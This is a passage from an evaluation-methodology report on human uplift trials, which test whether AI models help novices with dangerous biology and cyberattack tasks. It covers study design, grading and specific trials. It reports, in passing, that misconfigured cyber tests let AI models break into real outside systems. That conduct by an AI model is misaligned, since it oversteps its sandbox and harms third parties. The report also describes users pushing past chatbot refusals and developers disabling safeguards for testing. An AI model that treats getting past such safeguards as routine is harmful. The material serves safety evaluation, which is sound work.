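Most studies of written tasks last hours or days. Reflection AI gave participants five hours to write a plan, and Gupta and colleagues gave theirs six, plus four more for those who came back to revise. Anthropic allowed up to two days in its plan-writing trials. The RAND exercise was unusually long, at up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Some reports don't give a time limit, and one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it's often unclear from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week.

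Real campaigns take much longer than these tasks. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for several years. Someone who worked on a project for 20 hours a week would spend about 1,000 hours on it in a year, nearly 80 times the longest limit in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

A short limit can bias uplift in either direction. If AI mostly saves time, a short study will overstate its value to a patient attacker, who could get the same result more slowly without it. If AI is most useful as a tutor, a short study will understate its value, because participants have no time to learn. These invented success rates illustrate both cases:

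| Hours allowed | Internet only | AI that saves time | AI that teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| 50 | 20% | 32% | 28% |
| 500 | 40% | 42% | 65% |

In a five-hour study, the time-saving AI adds 15 percentage points and the teaching AI adds 1. After 500 hours, the time-saving AI adds 2 points and the teaching AI adds 25. A developer that ran only the five-hour study would wrongly conclude that the time-saving AI is the greater concern.

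Saving an attacker time can increase risk, though. An attacker who can finish in three months may avoid a police investigation that would have caught someone who needed two years. The threat model should therefore specify how long the attacker has, and researchers should explain how the study's time limit relates to that period.

Collecting interim answers can show whether AI does more than save participants time. Zhang and colleagues asked participants every 30 minutes for their best answer and their confidence in it. The AI group's scores rose on most task sets, while the internet group's stayed roughly flat. If AI only saved time, the internet group's scores should have climbed toward the AI group's as the deadline approached. An extra hour or two would probably not have closed the gap, although weeks of study might have.

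These curves are easy to misread because participants could stop once they felt they were making no progress, so the people still working at three hours were a selected group. Carrying forward each person's last answer keeps everyone in the comparison. Stopping every half hour to write an answer may also push people to commit to an idea earlier than they otherwise would.

Participants in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it about 35%. In a real project, an attacker this sure of a wrong answer could waste months acting on it.

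### Turning answers into scores

A rubric is a list of what graders should look for and how many points each item is worth. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and weights it by importance. For example, if three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that scores 2, 1 and 0 on them earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8 of the 12 possible weighted points, or 67%.

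When a task is very hard and its items are scored pass-or-fail, most participants can end up with zero, as happened in Reflection AI's trial. Twenty people without science backgrounds each used one of two models to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus, and an expert scored the plans on 14 weighted items. Seventeen people scored zero. The average was 6.6 with one model and 0.4 with the other, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the first group's total. Partial credit within each item might have revealed differences among the 17. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish this because it had no internet-only comparison group and nearly everyone scored zero.

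The designers of that rubric left out several key items so that it would not be dangerous if it leaked. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a plan could get full marks and still be missing something essential. Rubrics can also penalize good ideas that their designers didn't expect. In a separate test of models working alone, Reflection AI's model got little or no credit for approaches outside the strategies covered by the rubric.

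Even the scoring of multiple-choice questions affects measured uplift. On three of Zhang and colleagues' tests, participants got credit only if they selected every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements, and AI raises a person's chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 80%, an increase of a third. If the judgments are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right more than quadruples, from 7.8% (0.6⁵) to 32.8% (0.8⁵).

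Both figures are valid. All-or-nothing scoring suits a procedure that fails after a single mistake, while partial credit better shows how much someone knows. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, and the AI group did better on this measure at every checkpoint. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the stricter rule, though the rule does affect how large the advantage is.

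### Training graders and settling disagreements

Graders need instructions as well as a rubric, and ideally some practice plans to grade and discuss before the real ones. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to fill in missing steps from their own knowledge, and to judge each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. Without the second rule, an early mistake would lower the score for every later stage, and nobody could tell which stages AI had improved.

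Graders were also instructed not to penalize short bullet points if the important steps were there, because participants had a time limit and a real attacker might have weeks or months to write a plan. A model can write several pages in a minute, so if graders reward detail for its own sake, the AI group will gain points for writing faster, and this will distort the measured uplift.

Two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert also scored the plan. The final score was the average. Averaging separate scores costs less than having everyone meet to discuss every plan, as RAND's graders did, and stops one persuasive grader from swaying the others.

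The graders' employer also matters, since a developer's own staff may have an interest in the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had the consulting firm Deloitte grade plans in one of its trials.

### Hiding the group from graders

Graders may score plans differently if they know which ones involved AI, and they can sometimes tell from the writing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, free-text responses written with AI averaged about 92 words, compared with 41 for those written without it. The AI-assisted responses also contained more step-by-step lists and were slightly less clear. This could be a problem for written plans, but not for multiple-choice answers.

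Gupta and colleagues had participants in both groups fill in the same structured form, in the first person and future tense, after seeing the same sample plan. Staff then removed any mention of the model. These steps hide the obvious clues to which group a participant was in, but leave differences in length and phrasing.

Word limits for each section of the form would reduce those differences. An editor who doesn't know which group each plan came from could also rewrite all the plans in the same plain style. The editor must not correct mistakes, so a second person should compare a sample of the rewritten plans with the originals.

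Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess which group each plan came from. If the groups are equal in size, half the guesses should be right by chance. A higher rate could mean that style gave the plans away, or that graders assumed the better plans involved AI. Asking graders why they made each guess helps separate the two explanations.

### Measuring agreement between graders

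If two graders give the same plan very different scores, at least one of the scores is a poor measure of its quality. The simplest check is how often graders agree, but a high agreement rate can be misleading when most plans fail. Suppose two graders each pass 10 of 100 plans and give the same verdict on 88. They would have agreed on about 82 even if each had passed 10% of the plans at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

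Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare, so some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the same 100 plans, AC1 is about 0.85. Researchers should therefore name the measure they used and publish the counts behind it.

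For numerical scores, the usual measure of agreement between graders is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If real differences between plans have a variance of 2 and the graders' errors have a variance of 3, the intraclass correlation is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4. The other 60% of the variance in a single grader's scores would be error.

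Averaging several graders cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders when one grader's reliability is r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4 and four graders, the reliability is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.73. With eight graders it is 3.2 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.84. Going from one grader to four adds 0.33, but going from four to eight adds only 0.11. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 graders, so improving the rubric is often cheaper.

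Low reliability makes real uplift harder to detect. If AI improves the true quality of plans by half a standard deviation, the improvement is only about 0.32 standard deviations of the observed scores with one such grader, 0.43 with four and 0.46 with eight.

The formula assumes that graders make independent errors. If all eight favor long answers, averaging their scores won't remove the bias, and their high agreement will look reassuring. Experts from different fields can also rate the same plans very differently. Gupta and colleagues' operational experts gave the average biological plan written with AI about a 25% chance of successful delivery, while their technical experts gave it 7%. Adding more experts to either panel would have made its average more precise without showing which panel was right.

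### AI graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive; Gupta and colleagues, for example, needed 67 experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5 1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, warns that tests requiring expert judgment may become impractical as models improve faster. AI graders are the obvious alternative. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, two models from different companies scored human participants' answers using the same rubric they used for AI answers.

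AI graders work best with clear, simple scales. *BenchBench-Protocol* uses a three-point scale partly because a wider range makes AI scores less stable. When people checked an AI grader in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), they disagreed most about answers with a score of 2 out of 5, possibly because the rubric didn't make clear what counted as adding information.

The greater danger in an uplift study is that an AI grader will favor the AI group. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did, and participants with AI wrote longer responses. A grader might also favor text from its own model family. Using models from several companies, as Reflection AI did with a jury of three for some tests, reduces this second bias but not necessarily the bias toward length. Running one model eight times is not equivalent to using eight graders, because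 every run can repeat the same mistake.

Gupta and colleagues suggest letting AI produce first-pass scores for human experts to validate, but experts who see the AI's score first may be biased toward it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a better order, in which reviewers wrote their own rubric before seeing the answer, graded the answer, and only then saw the automated rubric and scores.

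For an uplift study, such a check should include a random sample of answers from each group and report the results for each group separately. If the AI grader scores everyone 2 points too high, the difference between the groups is still correct, but if it scores only the AI group 2 points too high, the estimate will include 2 points of uplift that don't exist. This can happen even if the grader's scores correlate closely with the experts' overall.

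## Laboratory trials with harmless stand-in procedures

A beginner can fail with a correct protocol, the written instructions for an experiment, because it may leave out things experienced people already know, such as what healthy cells look like or what to do after adding the wrong volume. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a beginner has to turn the protocol into many small actions, such as picking the right tube, choosing a setting and recovering when the expected growth doesn't appear. In a laboratory trial, participants do this hands-on work and researchers measure what they produce.

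The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts using only the internet. It confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols worked, but this doesn't show that the novices who wrote them could carry them out.

How much the need for tacit knowledge protects the public is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. A laboratory trial provides evidence on this even if AI makes no difference, because the internet group's results show how far beginners get without a teacher.

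### Removing the hazard

Many techniques that matter to a biological threat model are also routine in ordinary research, so participants can attempt them with harmless material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, ranks safety as the most important feature of a stand-in procedure. Because beginners make mistakes, a procedure is unsuitable if two individually safe substances are dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

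In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues also used unrelated material for each task, so participants could not combine the results into something dangerous. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain. Participants tried to make a virus-like particle as a stand-in for a dangerous virus. The particle carries genetic material into cells but doesn't cause disease and can't multiply by itself.

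The stand-in particle is generally simpler to make than some disease-causing viruses, so someone who makes it may still be unable to make a dangerous virus. Failure is more informative, because a person who can't make the particle will probably struggle with a harder virus under similar conditions.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented skills used in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless particle.

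Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in using the equipment. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, so the trial tested whether they could work out what to do as well as do it. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once.

Success depended on measurements of what participants submitted, taken by staff who did not know which group a sample came from.

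| Task | What participants had to achieve | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | Accurate, consistent handling of small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | Enough living cells after each of three rounds of growth | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | Two DNA molecules that matched their targets | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing the particle (core) | A minimum concentration of particles | 18.2% | 11.8% |
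| Measuring RNA | An estimate within a factor of two of the true amount | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | Success at each one | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group completed the core tasks, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

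The largest gap was in growing cells, at 13.6 percentage points (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants with good attendance, the gap was 17.2 points and statistically significant (p = 0.025). That analysis is weaker evidence, because attendance could have depended on which group participants were in. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the increased chance of a false positive.

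More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill people have traditionally learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, but they had assumed 53% when planning the study. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weak barrier, at least for this skill.

DNA assembly was a much greater obstacle. Five of the nine people in the internet group who produced the particle also assembled the DNA, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. The others could still make the particle because staff supplied the DNA for it. The AI group could therefore do better on two of the three core tasks and still have fewer people complete all three.

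The models were less useful for DNA assembly because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

### Speed and partial progress

AI seems to have helped participants grow cells faster. Hong and colleagues estimate that half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45. Successful participants typically needed three attempts in the AI group and four in the internet group. On the pipetting task, they typically needed five with AI and eight without it.

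Hong and colleagues also report that the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, about 53 days, so the six-day gap reflects the AI group's higher success rate as well as its speed. Time to success did not differ significantly for DNA assembly, particle production or RNA measurement.

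Pass-or-fail results hide partial progress. Someone who correctly assembled one of the two DNA molecules got the same result as someone who never started. To capture some of this progress, Hong and colleagues set an easier milestone for each task in advance:

| Task | AI group reaching the milestone | Internet group reaching the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| Assembling DNA | 28.6% | 23.7% |
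| Producing the particle | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 18.2% | 9.2% |

The milestone for particle production did not work as intended. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at the task but only 10 reached the milestone, which measured a different property of the sample. A milestone can show partial progress only if people normally reach it before they finish.

The researchers then divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to final success. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

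These 21 pieces of evidence are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps. The results for all four tasks also come from the same people. Some of the early steps show little skill. The first only required participants to report that they had started, and the second, in three of the tasks, only required them to request materials, whether or not they were the right ones.

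Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped more novices get started and make progress. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but researchers shouldn't assume it. In DNA assembly, more people reached the milestone in the AI group than in the internet group (22 versus 18), but fewer finished (12 versus 14).

### Why both groups preferred YouTube

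The AI group used the models more than any single website and did fewer internet searches than the internet group. Yet in exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some laboratory skills, such as avoiding contamination or judging whether cells are healthy, better than text does.

The survey compared YouTube with individual AI models, so people who found AI helpful could have divided their answers among several models. The results therefore don't show that YouTube was more helpful than AI as a whole. Both groups had YouTube, so its popularity is little evidence of what AI added, but it may help explain why the internet group did so well at growing cells.

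### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or use the product of one task in the next, and the DNA task was simpler than much real work of this kind. Passing three separate tasks is easier than completing a continuous project, in which a poor result at one stage can ruin the next. The completion rates therefore probably overstate how many similar novices could finish a whole project in the same time.

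The effect of these omissions on uplift is less clear. AI might be very useful for planning a laboratory, or it might add little if money and access to suppliers are the main problems. Other restrictions could have made participants less successful than a real novice. For example, they worked only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined person could read in the evenings and continue for months.

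The trial's rules also make results on individual tasks harder to interpret. Participants had to pass the pipetting task or spend ten days trying before they could move on, and they had to succeed at growing cells before attempting to produce the particle. AI could therefore raise the success rate for particle production just by helping more people reach that stage.

The published results give a rough idea of how much this mattered. In the AI group, 53 people succeeded at growing cells, and 14 of them (26%) produced the particle. In the internet group, 42 people grew cells and nine of them (21%) produced the particle. If only 21% of the 53 in the AI group had produced it, the success rate for the whole AI group would have been about 14.8% instead of 18.2%. By this calculation, nearly half of the 6.3-point gap in particle production came from more people in the AI group reaching that task.

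Comparing only the participants who reached the later task wouldn't isolate AI's effect on that task, because AI may have helped some weaker participants get through the first one. Comparing everyone assigned to each group is still valid, but the result includes AI's effect on who reached the later task.

Participants could also choose how to divide their time, so someone who made quick progress with cells might have spent longer on them and neglected the DNA task. The RNA task opened only at session 23. Nobody had more than 17 sessions for it, so low success rates on it may partly reflect a lack of time.

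One solution is a segmented design, which the Los Alamos researchers recommend. Participants attempt every stage, even if they failed the previous one, and researchers give them suitable starting material where necessary. This allows a fair comparison at each stage and shows where people fail. If researchers record whether participants finished each stage unaided before providing the material, they can also measure success across the whole sequence.

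### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos study was much smaller, with ten laboratory employees who had no hands-on biology experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, they tried to insert DNA into harmless bacteria, make the bacteria produce a protein and prepare a sample for testing. Anyone who failed could try again.

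On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. With so few people, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

Four AI users and three internet users completed every stage, but laboratory testing found the intended protein in samples from only three of the AI users and two of the internet users. Objective tests of the final product are therefore important, because a participant can appear to succeed at each step and still fail.

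The two studies also differed in how much help they allowed. In the Los Alamos study, an expert helped people who were stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt without telling them the next step. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it may have raised success in both groups and made the result less relevant to a novice working alone.

Watching participants revealed problems that were not visible in the success rates. During early development, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, but it repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users found its answers too long and lost time searching through them. The researchers advise observers to record what people do without guessing what they are thinking.

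They also recommend procedures that few or no people in the comparison group can finish. This avoids a ceiling effect but risks the floor effect that made the larger trial's main result hard to interpret.

They also suggest making an easy procedure harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabeling samples. These obstacles should match the threat model. A shortage of materials might be realistic for a lone attacker with little money, but mislabeled samples could make the study a test of puzzles that the attacker would never face.

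### Other laboratory studies

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier pilot from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The lack of measured uplift could be a ceiling effect, and eight people are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Anthropic took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. That conclusion also calls for caution, because success at basic procedures is weak evidence of success at harder ones.

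UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample size and no success rate for people without AI, so readers can't calculate uplift. More motivated participants could have both used AI more and succeeded more often, and Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells.

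Some laboratory experiments test the model's ideas instead of the user's skill. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to study how a model proposes, analyzes and improves experiments. These experiments can show whether a model produces useful ideas, but not how much people gain from using it.

### Repeating the trial and testing other threat models

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. For comparison, a personal post by one of the trial's researchers on METR's website puts the cost of LAB-Bench, the written test of biology research skills, at $2.9 million. The researcher argues that the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, is a bigger obstacle than money. The researcher also proposes laboratory trials about every six months, and thinks later ones could be quicker because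 the team has worked out many of the methods.

Active Site plans to repeat and refine its trial, and suggests extending the method to PhD students and to practical skills such as chemical synthesis. The University of Virginia commentator who wrote about the Los Alamos pilot is assembling a team for larger laboratory studies. Repeating the 2025 tasks with current models would be especially useful, because wrong advice was one of the main problems and newer models give it less often.

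*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, identifies a different gap. A novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which would make the novice's own lack of hands-on skill matter much less. Researchers could test this with harmless procedures by having technicians follow instructions from novices with and without AI, without knowing which novices had used it. They would need to decide beforehand how far technicians may correct mistakes, because a trial in which skilled technicians fix every bad instruction would measure their ability more than the novices'.

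## Trials of help with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are carried out on computers, so participants can use machines the researchers own to do much of what an attacker would do. Biology trials, by contrast, need harmless procedures to stand in for dangerous hands-on work. Many cyberattack studies use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Software can check the flag immediately, so researchers don't need experts to grade plans. Researchers can also give every participant an identical copy of a practice network, often called a cyber range.

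Skilled participants are easier to find for cyberattack trials than for biology trials, because many professionals and students practice hacking legally. But far more people express interest than finish. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), a study of attackers' behavior that did not test AI, 238 people expressed interest in joining two of the groups, and 42 completed the two-day sessions.

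Cyberattack trials are hard to make realistic because a real attacker faces an unfamiliar network, security staff who may intervene, and the risk of arrest. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute moved from public challenges to its own practice networks partly because the challenges were too simple and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

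### One design from start to finish

Suppose a government wants to know how much a new chatbot helps people who are not professional hackers break into a small company's network. Researchers could recruit 240 people and use a practical test to sort them into novices, programmers without security experience, and people with some security training. They would then randomly assign half of each tier to use the chatbot.

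Each participant gets eight hours and a private copy of a network. Researchers build the network for the trial because participants might find the solution to a public challenge online, or the model might have memorized it. Both groups get a web browser and the same standard security tools, and the AI group also gets the chatbot.

Participants need the internet for research, but the practice network must have no route to it, so the browser runs on a separate machine. Researchers should verify this isolation before anyone starts, because in 2026 misconfigured cybersecurity tests let AI models from Anthropic and other companies break into real outside systems. They should also restore the network to its original state after every attempt. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one AI model saved time by building on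 progress that a different model had left on the target.

The software records when each participant reaches each stage. In this invented scoring scheme, points are proportional to the time an expert would need:

| Stage | Evidence of reaching it | Expert time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A correct description of the network | 1 hour | 10 |
| Finding a weakness | A correct account of one usable weakness | 2 hours | 20 |
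| Gaining entry | The first flag | 3 hours | 30 |
| Final objective | The last flag | 4 hours | 40 |

Giving every step equal credit can exaggerate progress, because early steps tend to be quick. In the AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best AI run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) on a practice network, but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) an expert would need. Expert times are also rough. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for the same network.

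Comparing the time taken to reach each stage only among people who reach it can hide a benefit of AI. Suppose that in an eight-hour trial, 4 of 10 people finish a stage without AI, in four hours each. With AI, 8 of 10 finish, four of them in two hours and four in seven. The average among finishers is 4 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, so AI appears to slow people down. If researchers count everyone who didn't finish as having taken the full eight hours, the averages are 6.4 hours without AI and 5.2 with it.

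To keep AI out of the comparison group, researchers should check code editors and security products as well as search engines. They should list the permitted tools and versions and turn off any AI features. They can't replace the comparison group with contest scores, because AI may have affected those too. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's hacking competitions and found that the median time to a first hard solve in 2026 was five minutes. CyLab, the university's security institute, considers AI the most plausible main cause of recent shifts in the data.

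### Meta's 2024 trial with Llama 3

Meta ran an early trial of this kind before releasing its Llama 3 405B model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that 141 employees volunteered and 62 completed the study. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, whom Meta called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each participant spent an hour attacking one practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking another using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama. The model had no connection to the practice machines, so participants copied text back and forth. Meta measured progress through four phases: reconnaissance, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports using records of their commands.

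Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 in each condition (p = 0.34). Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour, although both machines were among the easiest on the training site.

The study's main weakness is that everyone worked without the model first. Meta randomized which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines could not explain the result. But practice in the first hour could have produced all seven of the novices' extra phases, and fatigue in the second hour could have hidden a larger benefit from the model. Some participants may also have rushed the second hour because their session was running into other meetings.

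A crossover design can reduce this problem by having some people use AI first. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable software, used a balanced crossover in which everyone completed two tasks with AI and two without it. Some participants did each task with AI, and others did it without. Separate groups for the two conditions also prevent people from applying what they learned from a model to later tasks without AI, but they need more people.

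Novices liked the model more than their results justified. Twenty-two of the 31 novices said they learned faster or more efficiently with it, but across all participants the correlations between reported benefits and time saved were below 0.2.

Wan and colleagues describe uplift as "negligible" in the main text. In the appendix, they say more accurately that they can't draw sound conclusions about whether the observed differences came from the model, chance or bias.

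### RAND's 2025 trial for the UK government

RAND ran a larger trial for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. It randomly assigned 157 people from different skill tiers to work with or without AI, which removed the fixed-order problem. Participants had eight hours for three attack chains, each from the first steps to a final objective. The AI groups used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

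Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so the null results on those chains mostly reflect a floor effect.

RAND suggests that AI may narrow the gap between novices and more skilled people, but calls the evidence limited. If the two tiers were the same size, the 95% confidence interval around the 13-point difference in uplift would extend roughly 30 points either way, so AI could easily help more skilled people more than novices.

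Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift. AI may have given them basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue. This could matter for security because more people might attempt attacks, even if few finish them. RAND recommends that future studies concentrate on bottlenecks, where a small improvement could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

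Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant.

The chatbots refused requests from half of the AI users, and 40% of those users needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with safeguarded chatbots. Meta's trial removed the safeguards but used a weaker model, so neither study shows how much an unrestricted 2025 model would have helped.

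### Human, human with AI, and AI alone

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

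This adds an AI-alone arm to the two human arms, and the three together can show whether people or the model limit performance. These invented success rates illustrate the possibilities:

| Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5% | AI adds little |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | People and AI each supply something the other lacks |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | Users get less from the AI than it can do by itself |
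| 10% | 90% | 90% | AI does nearly all the work |

The agent is equally capable in the last two rows, but uplift is 40 points in the first and 80 in the second, a difference that can be seen only in the results from the human arms.

However, RAND's three results come from more than one experiment. People used chatbots from 2025, while the agent used models from 2026 and could run commands directly. A newer model, better tools or the absence of an unskilled user could each explain the improvement. To separate these effects, researchers would have to use the same model in the human and AI-alone arms, and give some people a chatbot and others an agent.

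*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who used an assistant based on Claude models during a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The researchers also ran 12 agent configurations using the same models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed second, and two others would have placed third and fifth.

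Tang and colleagues mainly blame poor prompting by the human participants. The agents' ability to run commands without waiting for a person may also have contributed. Humans did better at reverse engineering (working out how finished software operates), so the agents had not made them redundant. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't estimate uplift.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a larger contest, comparing 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams did better with AI and less-skilled teams did worse. This conflicts with RAND's pattern for novices, but the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences between the participants could explain the conflict.

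The AI-alone arm needs to be specified as fully as the human arms, because its results depend on the number of attempts and the computing budget. An agent that succeeds in 40% of attempts will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 78% of the time. In the AI Security Institute's tests, increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) scored the model on a single response to each of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which shows less of what an agent could do if it could see an attempt fail and try again.

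### Live networks and defenders

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, under a policy that gave participants legal protection. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it, while university IT staff monitored the network. The best agent outscored nine of the ten professionals.

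Nobody had planted the weaknesses, so there was no complete list of correct answers. The researchers scored each finding for technical complexity and severity, and the choice of formula affected the ranking. The professional who came first overall would have come fourth on severity alone. Live networks also change, so if staff repair a weakness after one participant reports it, later participants face a different test.

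A practice network with active defenders would keep conditions more equal while testing whether attackers can avoid detection. If AI raised the share of people who reach the final objective from 20% to 50%, but defenders caught 70% of the successful attackers with AI and 25% of those without it, 15% of each group would succeed undetected. The trial would then find no uplift in undetected success, whereas a trial on a network without active defenders would find an uplift of 30 percentage points.

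Including defenders makes a trial more expensive, and their skill affects the result. Researchers should rotate defenders between the AI and comparison groups without telling them which group they are facing. Researchers should also decide whether defenders may use AI, because the attackers' uplift could look much larger if only the attackers have it.

### When a human trial still adds information

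Agents are beginning to fully solve even difficult practice networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network without human help in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

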